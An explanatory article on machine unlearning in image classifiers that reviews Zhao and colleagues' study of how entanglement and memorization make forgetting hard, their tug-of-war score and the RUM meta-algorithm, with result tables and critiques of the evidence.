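# What makes machine unlearning hard: entanglement, memorization and the RUM meta-algorithm

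## What is machine unlearning, and how is success measured?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", but a company that has deleted someone's photographs from its servers may still be running a classifier trained on them. A developer may also want a model to unlearn data that was mislabelled, poisoned by an attacker, or has gone out of date. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, according to *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou et al., 2023).

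Researchers have mostly tested unlearning methods by removing either a few random examples or one whole class. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, examined whether it matters which examples are removed. Its authors were Kairan Zhao, Meghdad Kurmanji, George-Octavian Bărbulescu, Eleni Triantafillou and Peter Triantafillou, from the University of Warwick, the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. They concluded that it matters a good deal, because unlearning gets harder when the model represents the unwanted examples much as it represents the rest, and when it has memorized them. They used that finding to build a procedure called RUM.

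### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set contains the training examples that must be removed, and the retain set contains all the others. The original model was trained on both. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so the forget set has no influence on it.

Retraining a model without the data to be forgotten would solve the problem, but it is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, which is too much to spend each time a user asks for data to be removed. Retraining is slow even on small problems. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining an image classifier took about 42 minutes, while the paper's own unlearning method took about two and a half. We also can't simply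 subtract an example's contribution from a network's weights. Training produces the weights through many small updates, each depending on the ones before, and tracing how a single example affected them is an open research problem.

What would it mean for a shortcut to be as good as retraining? Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so two retrained models already differ slightly from each other. The comparison therefore has to be between two distributions of models. Zhao and colleagues take their definition from the report on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*. For a fixed training set, forget set and training procedure, a method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if these two inequalities hold for every set R of possible models:

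Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

For any property a model might have, the probabilities that retraining and unlearning produce a model with that property may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the two kinds of model are nearly indistinguishable. At ε = 3 it is about 20, so the guarantee is very weak. The form of this definition comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data.

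Exact unlearning means ε = δ = 0. For neural networks, every known way to achieve it requires some retraining. One can split the data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions, so that deleting an example requires retraining only the model that used it. If the forget set has members in every shard, though, the operator has to retrain every model. Approximate unlearning methods adjust the original model instead. They need far less computation, but in general nobody knows their ε and δ.

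Researchers can estimate ε by experiment. Suppose a tester can tell unlearned models from retrained ones with a 5% error rate in each direction. If δ is zero, the competition report's formula gives an ε of at least log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A careful estimate requires many models of each kind, so most papers, including this one, use measures that take less computation.

### The eight methods

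Zhao and colleagues tested eight approximate methods. The simplest, Fine-tune, trains the original model for a few more passes over the retain set. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on. L1-sparse does the same but adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero. Jia and colleagues, who introduced L1-sparse, found in their experiments that unlearning works better on sparser networks.

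NegGrad changes the model's weights to raise its error on the forget set, the reverse of normal training. This tends to reduce accuracy on other data too. NegGrad+ counters this by also lowering the error on the retain set. SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, starts from two copies of the original model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" whose weights can change. Training pulls the student's output probabilities towards the teacher's on the retain set and pushes them away on the forget set. Doing both at once made training unstable, so SCRUB alternates between them and finishes with extra passes over the retain set.

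Influence unlearning adjusts the model's weights directly instead of training it further. It estimates what the weights would have been if the forget examples had been left out of training, and changes them to match. Calculating this adjustment exactly requires inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives, so in practice the method approximates it.

The remaining two are relabelling methods. Random-label assigns random labels to the forget examples and trains the model on them. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes an early version that uses only incorrect labels and needs very few training steps. SalUn (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also trains on random labels, but it updates only the weights that most affect the model's error on the forget set, by default half of the model's weights, and adds a loss term that protects accuracy on the retain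 set.

### Why lower accuracy on the forget set is not the goal

Low accuracy on the forget set is a poor measure of unlearning, because a model retrained without that data can still classify most of it correctly. When Jia and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the retrained model correctly classified 94.6% of the removed photographs and 94.4% of ordinary test photographs. These figures should be close, since neither group was in the retrained model's training data, and it can recognise a new photograph of a frog because it was trained on others. A method that drove accuracy on the forget set to zero would miss the retrained model's accuracy by 95 points, while leaving the original model unchanged would miss it by about 5.

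Overshooting can also defeat the purpose of a privacy request. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that a conspicuously poor result on one example can reveal that someone had it removed. They accept that maximum error is sometimes the right aim, for instance when the forget set carries a bias that the model should never reproduce. Zhao and colleagues use the retrained model as the standard throughout.

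### Membership inference and the MIA gap

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top answer is right. A membership inference attack (MIA) uses finer signals, such as the model's confidence, to guess whether a given example was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. In unlearning, the attacker tries to distinguish unlearned examples from examples the model never trained on, and it is a sign of success if the attacker does no better than chance.

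Zhao and colleagues use a simple attack, following Jia and colleagues. They draw equal numbers of examples from the retain set and the test set, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups by the model's confidence. They then run the classifier on the forget set and record the share it labels "non-training". The MIA gap is the absolute difference between this share for the unlearned model and for the retrained model, so zero is ideal.

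An unlearning method's score has to be compared with the retrained model's, because the share of the forget set that the attack labels "non-training" can be misleading on its own. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, that share was only 13% for the retrained model, even though it had trained on none of the forget set. A method that scored 60% would seem to have forgotten more, but it would be much further from the retrained model's result.

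This simple attack applies the same rule to every example, which also limits what a small MIA gap can prove. Hayes, Triantafillou and colleagues built attacks that fit a separate rule to each example, using models that had unlearned it and models that had never trained on it. These attacks were much stronger, and they showed that the usual ones overstate the privacy that unlearning provides. With two leading unlearning methods, over half of the examples in the retain set became more exposed after unlearning than before. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) targeted the most vulnerable examples. Against a NegGrad-type method on CIFAR-10, their attack identified at least 20% of the unlearned targets while wrongly flagging 1% of examples that had never been in training. Because the MIA gap is an average, a small gap may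 not mean that a person with an unusual photograph is protected.

### The tug-of-war score

Unlearning pulls in two directions, since changes that remove the forget set's influence can damage everything else. The competition had scored entries by multiplying a measure of forgetting by the model's relative accuracy on the retain and test sets. Zhao and colleagues kept the idea of a product and replaced the expensive forgetting measure with plain accuracy. Their tug-of-war score (ToW) is

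ToW = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

where each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on that set, written as a fraction. A score of 1 means that all three accuracies match. Because the differences are absolute, forgetting too much costs as much as forgetting too little.

Consider the original CIFAR-10 model, with no unlearning at all, when the forget set holds the 3,000 most memorized training photographs:

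| | Original model | Retrained model | Difference | Factor in ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 100% | 23.4% | 0.766 | 0.234 |
| Retain set | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Test set | 84.4% | 83.0% | 0.014 | 0.986 |

The product is 0.231. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from the first row, because the original model gets all of these photographs right, while a model that had never trained on them would get fewer than a quarter right. The MIA gap is also large, at 0.96.

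On the same photographs, influence unlearning brings accuracy on the forget set down to 74.6%, which alone would raise the tug-of-war (ToW) score to 0.49. But it also lowers accuracy on the retain set by about 11 points and leaves test accuracy 12 points below the retrained model's, so ToW ends up at 0.38.

ToW is easy to compute and interpret, but it uses only the models' outputs, averaged over examples. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto had already raised the worry in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) that a network might keep information about deleted data and merely suppress it in its answers, which ToW cannot detect. ToW also cannot distinguish two models that reach the same accuracy but get different examples wrong.

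Zhao and colleagues tried to address this last point by counting the examples on which the unlearned and retrained models give different predictions. They describe the rates as low, at roughly 3 to 5% for the least memorized forget set and 7 to 15% for the most memorized, although their table includes rates as high as 13.5% and 18.5%, respectively. They take the result as support for ToW, but the support is thin. On the most memorized photographs, the original model must disagree with the retrained one at least 76% of the time, yet its listed rate is 7.3%. The count therefore evidently combines the forget set with many more other examples. Influence unlearning, which has the better ToW of the two, also has the higher disagreement rate, at 18.5%.

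Computing ToW also requires a retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. That is reasonable when comparing methods in research. But Zhao and colleagues also tuned each method's settings to get the best ToW, so their scores show how well a method can do when a retrained model is available to guide the tuning. An operator with a real deletion request would have to choose the settings without one.

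Some researchers doubt that unlearning should be judged by comparison with a retrained model. Kurmanji and colleagues summarize two objections. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost the same weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that unlearning took place. Retraining with different settings also gives a different model, so unlearning may have succeeded even if the result does not match one particular retrained model.

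With language models, a retrained model may not be available as the standard. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, find that most optimization-based methods still combine a removal loss with a retention loss, much as NegGrad+ does. But they also find that the target is now often a fact or capability the model learned from unknown records, so nobody can say which examples to leave out when retraining.

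## Why do entanglement and memorization make unlearning hard?

Zhao and colleagues tested two explanations of why some forget sets are harder to unlearn than others. The first is entanglement. If a network represents the forget set and the retain set similarly, a change meant to erase what it learned from the forget set may also damage what it learned from the retain set. The second is memorization. If a model gets an example right only because it trained on it, unlearning has to change the model's answer, but little has to change for an example it would have got right anyway. Their experiments support the memorization explanation well, but the evidence for entanglement is weaker because the forget sets they used to test it also differed in memorization.

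### The entanglement score

An image classifier turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and the network's last layer picks a class from that list. Photographs that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together. The entanglement score (ES) uses the embeddings from the original model, before any unlearning:

ES = [ mean over R of ‖φ − μ_R‖² + mean over S of ‖φ − μ_S‖² ] / [ ½ × ( ‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖² ) ]

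Here φ is the embedding of one photograph, R is the retain set and S is the forget set. The average embeddings of the two sets are μ_R and μ_S, and μ is the average over all the training data. The numerator adds up the spread within each set, and the denominator measures how far each set's average lies from the overall average. ES is therefore high when both sets are spread around nearly the same point. Zhao and colleagues adapted ES from a ratio that *Unraveling Meta-Learning* (2020) used to measure how well a network separates classes of images.

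The formula scores a forget set but doesn't show how to build one with a chosen score. The researchers therefore measured how far each training photograph's embedding lay from the overall average, sorted the photographs by that distance, and took blocks of 3,000. The 3,000 furthest photographs became the low-ES set, and blocks further down the list became the medium and high sets. On CIFAR-10, the low, medium and high sets had ES values of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

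They checked the ordering with maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of how far apart two groups of points are. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.052 to 0.028 as ES rose, which supports the ordering. On CIFAR-100, it fell by less than 0.1%, which is much weaker support.

These are some of the tug-of-war (ToW) scores on CIFAR-10, where 1 means that the model matches the retrained model's accuracy:

| | Low ES | Medium ES | High ES |
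|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tune | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random-label | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

All eight methods did worse on the high-ES set than on the low-ES set, though Fine-tune and SCRUB lost only a few points. The pattern also held on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs in 200 classes. With a ResNet-18, SalUn fell from 0.920 to 0.579, and NegGrad+ from 0.921 to 0.854.

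### The memorization score

Vitaly Feldman proposed the memorization score in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). For a training procedure A, a dataset D and an example i with image x and label y, it is

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[a model trained on D predicts y for x] − Pr[a model trained on D without i predicts y for x]

The score uses probabilities because training is partly random. Suppose models trained on a mislabelled photograph always reproduce its wrong label, while models trained without it give that label 5% of the time. The photograph's score would be 0.95. A typical picture of a frog might score 0.02, because a model can learn to recognise it from other frog pictures.

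In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that some of the images with high scores were unusual examples, while others were outliers or mislabelled. Memorizing these images helps a model. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, about 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random group of the same size.

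Calculating the scores exactly would mean retraining many times without each example, or millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they then compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. Even so, timings in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) imply that computing the scores for CIFAR-10 took over 900 times as long as retraining the model once. A substitute that needs much less computation is the C-proxy, the model's average confidence in the correct label over the course of training. It ranks CIFAR-10 photographs in nearly the reverse order of their memorization scores, with a correlation of −0.80.

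Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets from the 3,000 photographs with the lowest scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. ToW on CIFAR-10 came out as follows:

| | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |

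The first row follows almost directly from the definition. A retrained model still gets 99.7% of the least memorized photographs right, so the original model already nearly matches it. On the most memorized photographs, the two models differ greatly, as in the earlier worked example.

How much of that gap the methods close is more informative. NegGrad+ ends up furthest from the retrained model on the most memorized photographs, but it also starts furthest away. It removes about 56% of the original model's shortfall from a perfect score there, compared with 39% on the medium set. "Harder" therefore means that more of the forget set's influence remains at the end, not that the method removes less of it.

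The scores seem too high on CIFAR-10. If an example's score is about 0.5, a model that never trained on it should get it right about half the time, but the retrained model got 73.6% of the medium set right. Estimating the scores with models trained on only part of the data would inflate them, since those models have fewer similar photographs to learn from. The experiment only needs the scores to rank examples correctly, so the error probably has little effect on the results. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) later used the same scores to build forget sets of varying difficulty.

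### Why relabelling methods forget too much

The two relabelling methods, SalUn and Random-label, did better on highly memorized photographs than on the least memorized ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to excessive forgetting. When a photograph is barely memorized, random labels push the model away from an answer it would have got right even if it had never trained on that photograph. After SalUn, the model got 81.3% of the least memorized CIFAR-10 photographs right, 18 points below the retrained model. The membership inference attack classified 96% of them as never having been in training, compared with 1% for the retrained model.

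*FaLW* (2026) gives a more formal account of methods that use only the forget set. The more confident a model is in the right label, the harder random labelling pushes it away from that label. The procedure doesn't detect when the model's confidence has fallen to what it would have been without the example, so it continues for too long.

The same aggressiveness helps on highly memorized photographs, because the retrained model also gets most of them wrong. SalUn reduced accuracy on that set to 32.3% and Random-label reduced it to 22.7%, both closer to the retrained model's 23.4% than NegGrad+'s 48.4%.

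This reverse trend did not appear on CIFAR-100, where SalUn's ToW fell from 0.964 on the least memorized set to 0.564 and then 0.538 on the more memorized ones. On the least memorized set, SalUn hardly changed the model, and its accuracy on the forget photographs was 99.9%, the same as the retrained model's. Changing the model as little on CIFAR-10 would have scored close to the original model's 0.988. The researchers tuned for ToW, so SalUn's 0.774 suggests that the settings they searched did not include one gentle enough. Relabelling may be risky for easy examples, but how badly it does depends on the settings.

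### Did entanglement cause the difficulty?

In the first table, the original model's ToW falls from 0.944 to 0.759 as ES rises. This is a warning sign, because that model is unchanged and the drop therefore cannot be collateral damage from unlearning.

The retrained model, which didn't train on these photographs, gets 95.1% of the low-ES ones right but only 77.3% of the high-ES ones. The high-ES photographs are also more memorized. The average memorization score is 0.084 in the low set, 0.134 in the medium set and 0.390 in the high set. A likely reason is that the researchers sorted the photographs by distance from the overall average, which also sorts them partly by memorization. A trained classifier tends to gather each class into its own cluster away from that average, so the photographs near it are often hard to assign to one class.

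Accuracy on the retain set is a more direct test, since collateral damage should appear there. NegGrad+'s score fell from 0.941 to 0.800 on CIFAR-10, yet its accuracy on the retain set was still 99.97% at high ES. Nearly all of the loss in score came from forgetting too little, as it got 95.2% of the forget set right, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. These figures don't show collateral damage, but they don't rule out entanglement either, because the researchers tuned for ToW and may have chosen a setting that forgot less in order to avoid damage.

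Zhao and colleagues offer a specific explanation for the poor results of relabelling methods at high ES. If a forget photograph and a retained photograph have nearly the same embedding, training the model to mislabel one will make it mislabel the other. SalUn's accuracy on the retain set should then fall as ES rises. The paper's appendix gives these figures:

| SalUn's accuracy on the retain set | Low ES | Medium ES | High ES |
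|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 91.4% | 99.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100.0% | 79.0% | 91.9% |

Only Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18 shows a steady fall. Even there, NegGrad fell from 98.9% to 80.4% without any relabelling, so the damage is not specific to methods that relabel. On CIFAR-10 the trend is in the opposite direction, and SalUn's low ToW at high ES again comes from forgetting too much, since its accuracy on the forget set is 40.7%, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. Random-label fits the explanation slightly better on CIFAR-10, with retain accuracy falling from 95.4% to 91.9%, but most of its loss in ToW also comes from excessive forgetting.

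ES is also a coarse test of this explanation, because the explanation concerns close neighbours and the score depends only on averages and overall spread. Two forget sets could have the same ES even if one was very close to certain retained photographs and the other was not.

### How entangled is an ordinary forget set?

The paper gives no ES for a random forget set, but a short calculation supplies one. The calculation is the present writer's own. Suppose that n training examples have an average squared distance V from their overall average, and someone picks m of them at random to forget. The spread within each set is then about V, so the numerator of ES is about 2V. The average of m random examples typically misses the overall average by a squared distance of (V/m) × (1 − m/n). The retain set is much larger, so its average barely moves and we can ignore it. This gives

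ES ≈ 2V / [ ½ × (V/m) × (1 − m/n) ] = 4m / (1 − m/n)

V cancels out, so the result does not depend on the network. With m = 3,000 and n = 45,000, as on CIFAR-10, the result is roughly 13,000. Individual random sets vary around that figure.

The "high" set in the CIFAR-10 experiment scored 1,612, about an eighth of this. All three ES sets were therefore much less entangled than a random set would be, and the experiment did not cover the range where scattered deletion requests would probably fall. In the formula, ES also grows with the size of the forget set, so scores for sets of different sizes are not comparable. A random set of 1,000 would score only about 4,100.

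ES alone does not determine difficulty. The forget sets from the memorization experiment had ES values of 21,134 for low memorization, 32,786 for medium and 14,737 for high, all far above that of the "high" ES set. The low-memorization set had 13 times the ES of the high-ES set, yet it was one of the easiest in the study. NegGrad+ reached 0.965 on it, compared with 0.800 on the high-ES set.

Zhao and colleagues use some of the same numbers to argue that entanglement and memorization are distinct. Each of their ES sets contains photographs with memorization scores ranging from 0 to 1. Grouping photographs by memorization also did not produce sets with low entanglement, even for the most memorized photographs, where one might have expected it. They left the interaction between the two factors to future work.

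The argument shows that ES and memorization measure different things, but they still rose together in the ES experiment. The memorization experiment is less open to this objection because its most memorized set had the lowest ES of the three and was still the hardest for most methods. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, also point out that varying the data leaves entanglement confounded with other factors, and they vary entanglement in the model instead.

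### Later measures of difficulty

Several researchers have since looked for measures with a firmer theoretical basis. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) use per-instance privacy loss to predict how many steps of fine-tuning a model needs before it resembles the retrained one. At each training step, they take the size of an example's gradient, which indicates how strongly that example pulls on the model's weights. They use a formula from differential privacy to convert this size into a limit on how much the example could have affected the model at that step, then add up these limits over training to get the privacy loss. The total limits how far the distribution of models trained with the example can differ from the distribution of models trained without it.

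For fine-tuning with random noise added at every step, they prove that a number of steps k is enough to unlearn one example if

k ≥ a × ln((b × P + c) / d)

where P is the example's privacy loss and the other quantities depend on the training set-up and on how close a match one wants. Because of the logarithm, an example with ten times the privacy loss needs at most a fixed number of extra steps.

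To test this, they ranked CIFAR-10 photographs by privacy loss, built five forget sets of 1,000, and fine-tuned until the model was within 5% of the retrained model's results. Sets with higher privacy loss took longer to unlearn, even when training used no added noise. Privacy loss agreed closely with the C-proxy, but the photographs it ranked hardest took longer to unlearn than those the C-proxy ranked hardest. Privacy loss is closer to memorization than to entanglement because it concerns what would change if an example were absent. The result therefore supports the memorization finding without relying on ToW. However, the theory covers only one example at a time, and the available bounds for groups were too loose to distinguish easy forget sets from hard ones.

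In *How Hard Can It Be?* (ICML 2026), Chen, Niu and colleagues start from the conflict between forgetting and retaining. They consider earlier measures, including those of Zhao and colleagues, largely heuristic. Their hardness measure, κ, is the dot product of the gradients of the error on the retain set and the error on the forget set. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that raises error on the forget set will tend to raise it on the retain set too.

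The paper considers a single small step of length at most R that must raise the forget set's error by at least Q. The least possible damage to the retain set never decreases as κ rises, provided the gradients' lengths stay the same. With gradients of length 1 and Q equal to half of R, which matches the paper's usual settings, ordinary training on the retain set is enough to produce the required forgetting if κ is at or below −0.5. For κ between −0.5 and about 0.87, a suitable step can achieve the forgetting without harming the retain set. Above that, where the gradients are less than 30 degrees apart, some damage to the retain set is unavoidable.

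On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues started with a forget set drawn from a single class and gradually replaced its photographs with random ones from the whole dataset. As the forget set came to resemble the retain set, κ rose almost in proportion, and improving on both goals became harder for every method. This is weaker evidence for entanglement than it looks, because they count any rise in the forget set's error as better forgetting. Judged against a retrained model, a large rise on a random forget set would be a mistake.

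The same request can be impossible under one of the two standards and easy under the other. The lay summary of *How Hard Can It Be?* gives the example of a computer with several copies of an image, where "forgetting just one of the copies is impossible". If the aim is to match a retrained model, this is about the easiest request possible, because a model retrained on the remaining copies would still have learned the image. The original model therefore needs no changes.

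## How does RUM work, and how much does it help?

RUM, the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm, splits a forget set into subsets of similar examples and unlearns the subsets one after another, choosing a method for each. Zhao and colleagues designed it because no single method did best at every level of memorization. In their experiments, splitting by memorization raised the tug-of-war (ToW) score of every method they tried it with. There is less evidence that using different methods for different subsets helps further. The forget sets they used were also unusually well suited to RUM.

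### The procedure

RUM contains no new way of changing a model's weights. It is a set of decisions about how to use existing methods:

1. Split the forget set into subsets S₁ to S_K, so that the examples within each subset have similar memorization scores.
2. Choose an unlearning method for each subset. One option is to do nothing.
3. Choose the order in which to unlearn the subsets.
4. Apply the methods in that order, starting each step from the model that the previous step produced.

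The retained data changes from step to step. If R is the retain set, the retained data at step i is

R_i = R ∪ S_{i+1} ∪ … ∪ S_K

Subsets not yet processed therefore count as data to keep, so the model may continue training on examples that it will soon have to unlearn. This makes each step an ordinary unlearning problem, whose target is a model retrained without the examples removed so far. Once a subset has been processed, the model never trains on it as retained data again.

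An operator could split the forget set by entanglement or some other property instead. Zhao and colleagues tested only memorization, with three subsets.

### One request from start to finish

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the training set has 45,000 photographs and the forget set has 3,000. The forget set contains the 1,000 with the lowest memorization scores, the 1,000 with scores closest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest scores. The best-scoring version of RUM handles the three groups as follows.

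**Low memorization: do nothing.** The original model already treats these photographs much as a retrained one would.

To unlearn the **medium-memorization subset**, RUM fine-tunes the model for ten more passes over 43,000 photographs: the 42,000 in the retain set and the 1,000 highly memorized ones that it has yet to unlearn. The model no longer trains on the medium subset, so its accuracy on those photographs gradually falls.

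RUM uses SalUn on the last 1,000 photographs, which are highly memorized. SalUn trains the model on random labels for these photographs and on the true labels for the 42,000 retained ones. SalUn tends to make the model forget too much, but this does little harm here because a retrained model would get most of these photographs wrong.

The table compares the result with using SalUn on all 3,000 photographs at once:

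| | Retrained model | SalUn, all at once | RUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | 64.2% | 40.1% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on the retain set | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 83.9% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Share of forget set judged "non-training" | 54.9% | 92.3% | 51.5% |
| ToW | 1 | 0.731 | 0.965 |

### Does splitting the forget set help?

To find out how much of this comes from the split alone, Zhao and colleagues also ran refinement-only RUM, which uses the same method on every subset. They compared it with using the method once on the whole forget set, and with using it in sequence on three random subsets of 1,000. These are the ToW scores:

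| | All at once | Three random subsets | Three memorization subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Fine-tune | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10, L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100, Fine-tune | 0.734 | 0.589 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100, L1-sparse | 0.824 | 0.604 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ | 0.861 | 0.613 | 0.921 |
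| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.614 |

The random subsets are a control for request size and training time. Refinement-only RUM splits one large request into three smaller ones and usually trains the model for longer. Either change might have raised the scores by itself. But the random split makes both changes too, and it scored lower than unlearning everything at once in all eight rows, so these changes can't explain the gain.

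The random split may be a weaker baseline than it should be, however. Going by the paper's accuracy figures, leaving the original model unchanged would score about 0.64 on CIFAR-10. NegGrad+ on random subsets scored slightly worse, at 0.632. Its final model still classified 99.6% of the forget set correctly, with about a dozen mistakes in 3,000 photographs, so even the last step hardly affected the 1,000 photographs it was meant to remove. Weaker unlearning settings than necessary would explain this, and some of the gap between random and memorization subsets may come from tuning.

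Unlearning everything at once is the fairer baseline. Against it, all eight results improve, by 0.05 to 0.16. In four of the eight, including NegGrad+ on both datasets, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, since each figure is an average of only three runs. Results from the membership inference attack (MIA) are less consistent. For Fine-tune on CIFAR-10, the MIA gap was 0.099 with memorization subsets and 0.098 with random ones.

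The gain also appears in vision transformers, a different kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) tested four methods on three of these networks. On CIFAR-100, splitting by an estimate of memorization raised ToW in all twelve comparisons. NegGrad+'s ToW rose from 0.851 to 0.975 on one network and from 0.888 to 0.931 on another. These comparisons did not include a random split, and two of the study's three authors also worked on the original paper.

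The one outside test of RUM is hard to interpret. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a ToW of 0.83 for RUM on 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.99 for their own method, a small network that predicts the weights a retrained model would have. They don't say which unlearning methods they used inside RUM or how they chose the photographs, so RUM's lower score may reflect a different set-up.

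### Does choosing a method for each subset help?

On CIFAR-10, the full version of RUM had a ToW score of 0.965 ± 0.014, the best result in the study. Refinement-only RUM with Fine-tune scored 0.937 ± 0.052. These intervals overlap, so the scores don't establish that mixing methods is better than using Fine-tune three times. Mixing has a clearer advantage on the MIA gap, which was 0.034 compared with 0.099 for Fine-tune alone. Mixing also avoids one round of training, because it does nothing to the first subset.

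On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ had been the best method at every level of memorization, so full RUM, which chooses a method for each subset, was identical to refinement-only RUM with NegGrad+.

Zhao and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 methods based on their earlier difficulty experiments, which used larger forget sets built the same way from the same dataset. For instance, the 1,000 most memorized photographs are among the 3,000 on which SalUn had already done best. They did not test these choices on photographs that weren't used to make them.

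The main RUM comparison also leaves out SCRUB, a strong candidate. The paper calls Fine-tune the best method for medium memorization, but in its table SCRUB scores 0.923 and Fine-tune 0.884. In an appendix, refinement-only RUM with SCRUB reached 0.945 on CIFAR-10, with the forget set split using a less compute-intensive estimate of memorization. A sequence with SCRUB in the middle might therefore beat the published one, but the paper doesn't test it.

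### Why the order matters

Zhao and colleagues tried going from low to high memorization and from high to low:

| | ToW, low to high | ToW, high to low | MIA gap, low to high | MIA gap, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Fine-tune | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.031 | 0.221 |
| CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, L1-sparse | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.033 | 0.044 |

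Reversing the order hardly changes ToW, but it makes the MIA gap seven times larger for SalUn. The two SalUn models reach similar ToW scores in different ways. Going from low to high leaves accuracy on the forget set at 62.9%, close to the retrained model's 64.2%, but lowers test accuracy by about six points. Going from high to low preserves test accuracy better but forgets too little, with 74.6% of the forget set still classified correctly. The attack then labels too few of the forgotten photographs "non-training".

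Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on each subset after every step. When SalUn starts with the least memorized photographs, it pushes accuracy on them well below the retrained model's, as it did in the difficulty experiments. Later steps reverse most of that damage because they train the model on tens of thousands of other photographs, many of them similar. This repair explains much of SalUn's improvement from 0.731 to 0.887. If the least memorized photographs come last, no later steps can repair the damage.

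Low to high is not always the better order. For Fine-tune on CIFAR-10 and NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100, the reverse order gave a smaller MIA gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest a link to the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the examples most exposed to attack makes others more exposed, but they did not test that explanation.

### The cost of finding memorized examples

RUM requires identifying which examples the model has memorized, and computing the memorization scores takes hundreds of times as long as retraining. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) lists this computation time first among RUM's limitations. The objection is decisive against the original form of RUM, since anyone with enough compute to calculate the scores could retrain the model instead.

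A cheap substitute largely removes the problem. In their follow-up of October 2024, Zhao and Triantafillou compared six, including the confidence-based C-proxy. The table shows four of them, with computing time as a percentage of the time needed to retrain:

| | Correlation with memorization, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-proxy | −0.80 | −0.91 | 17% | 8% |
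| Binary accuracy | −0.71 | −0.89 | 17% | 7% |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 16% | 3% |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 197% | 243% |

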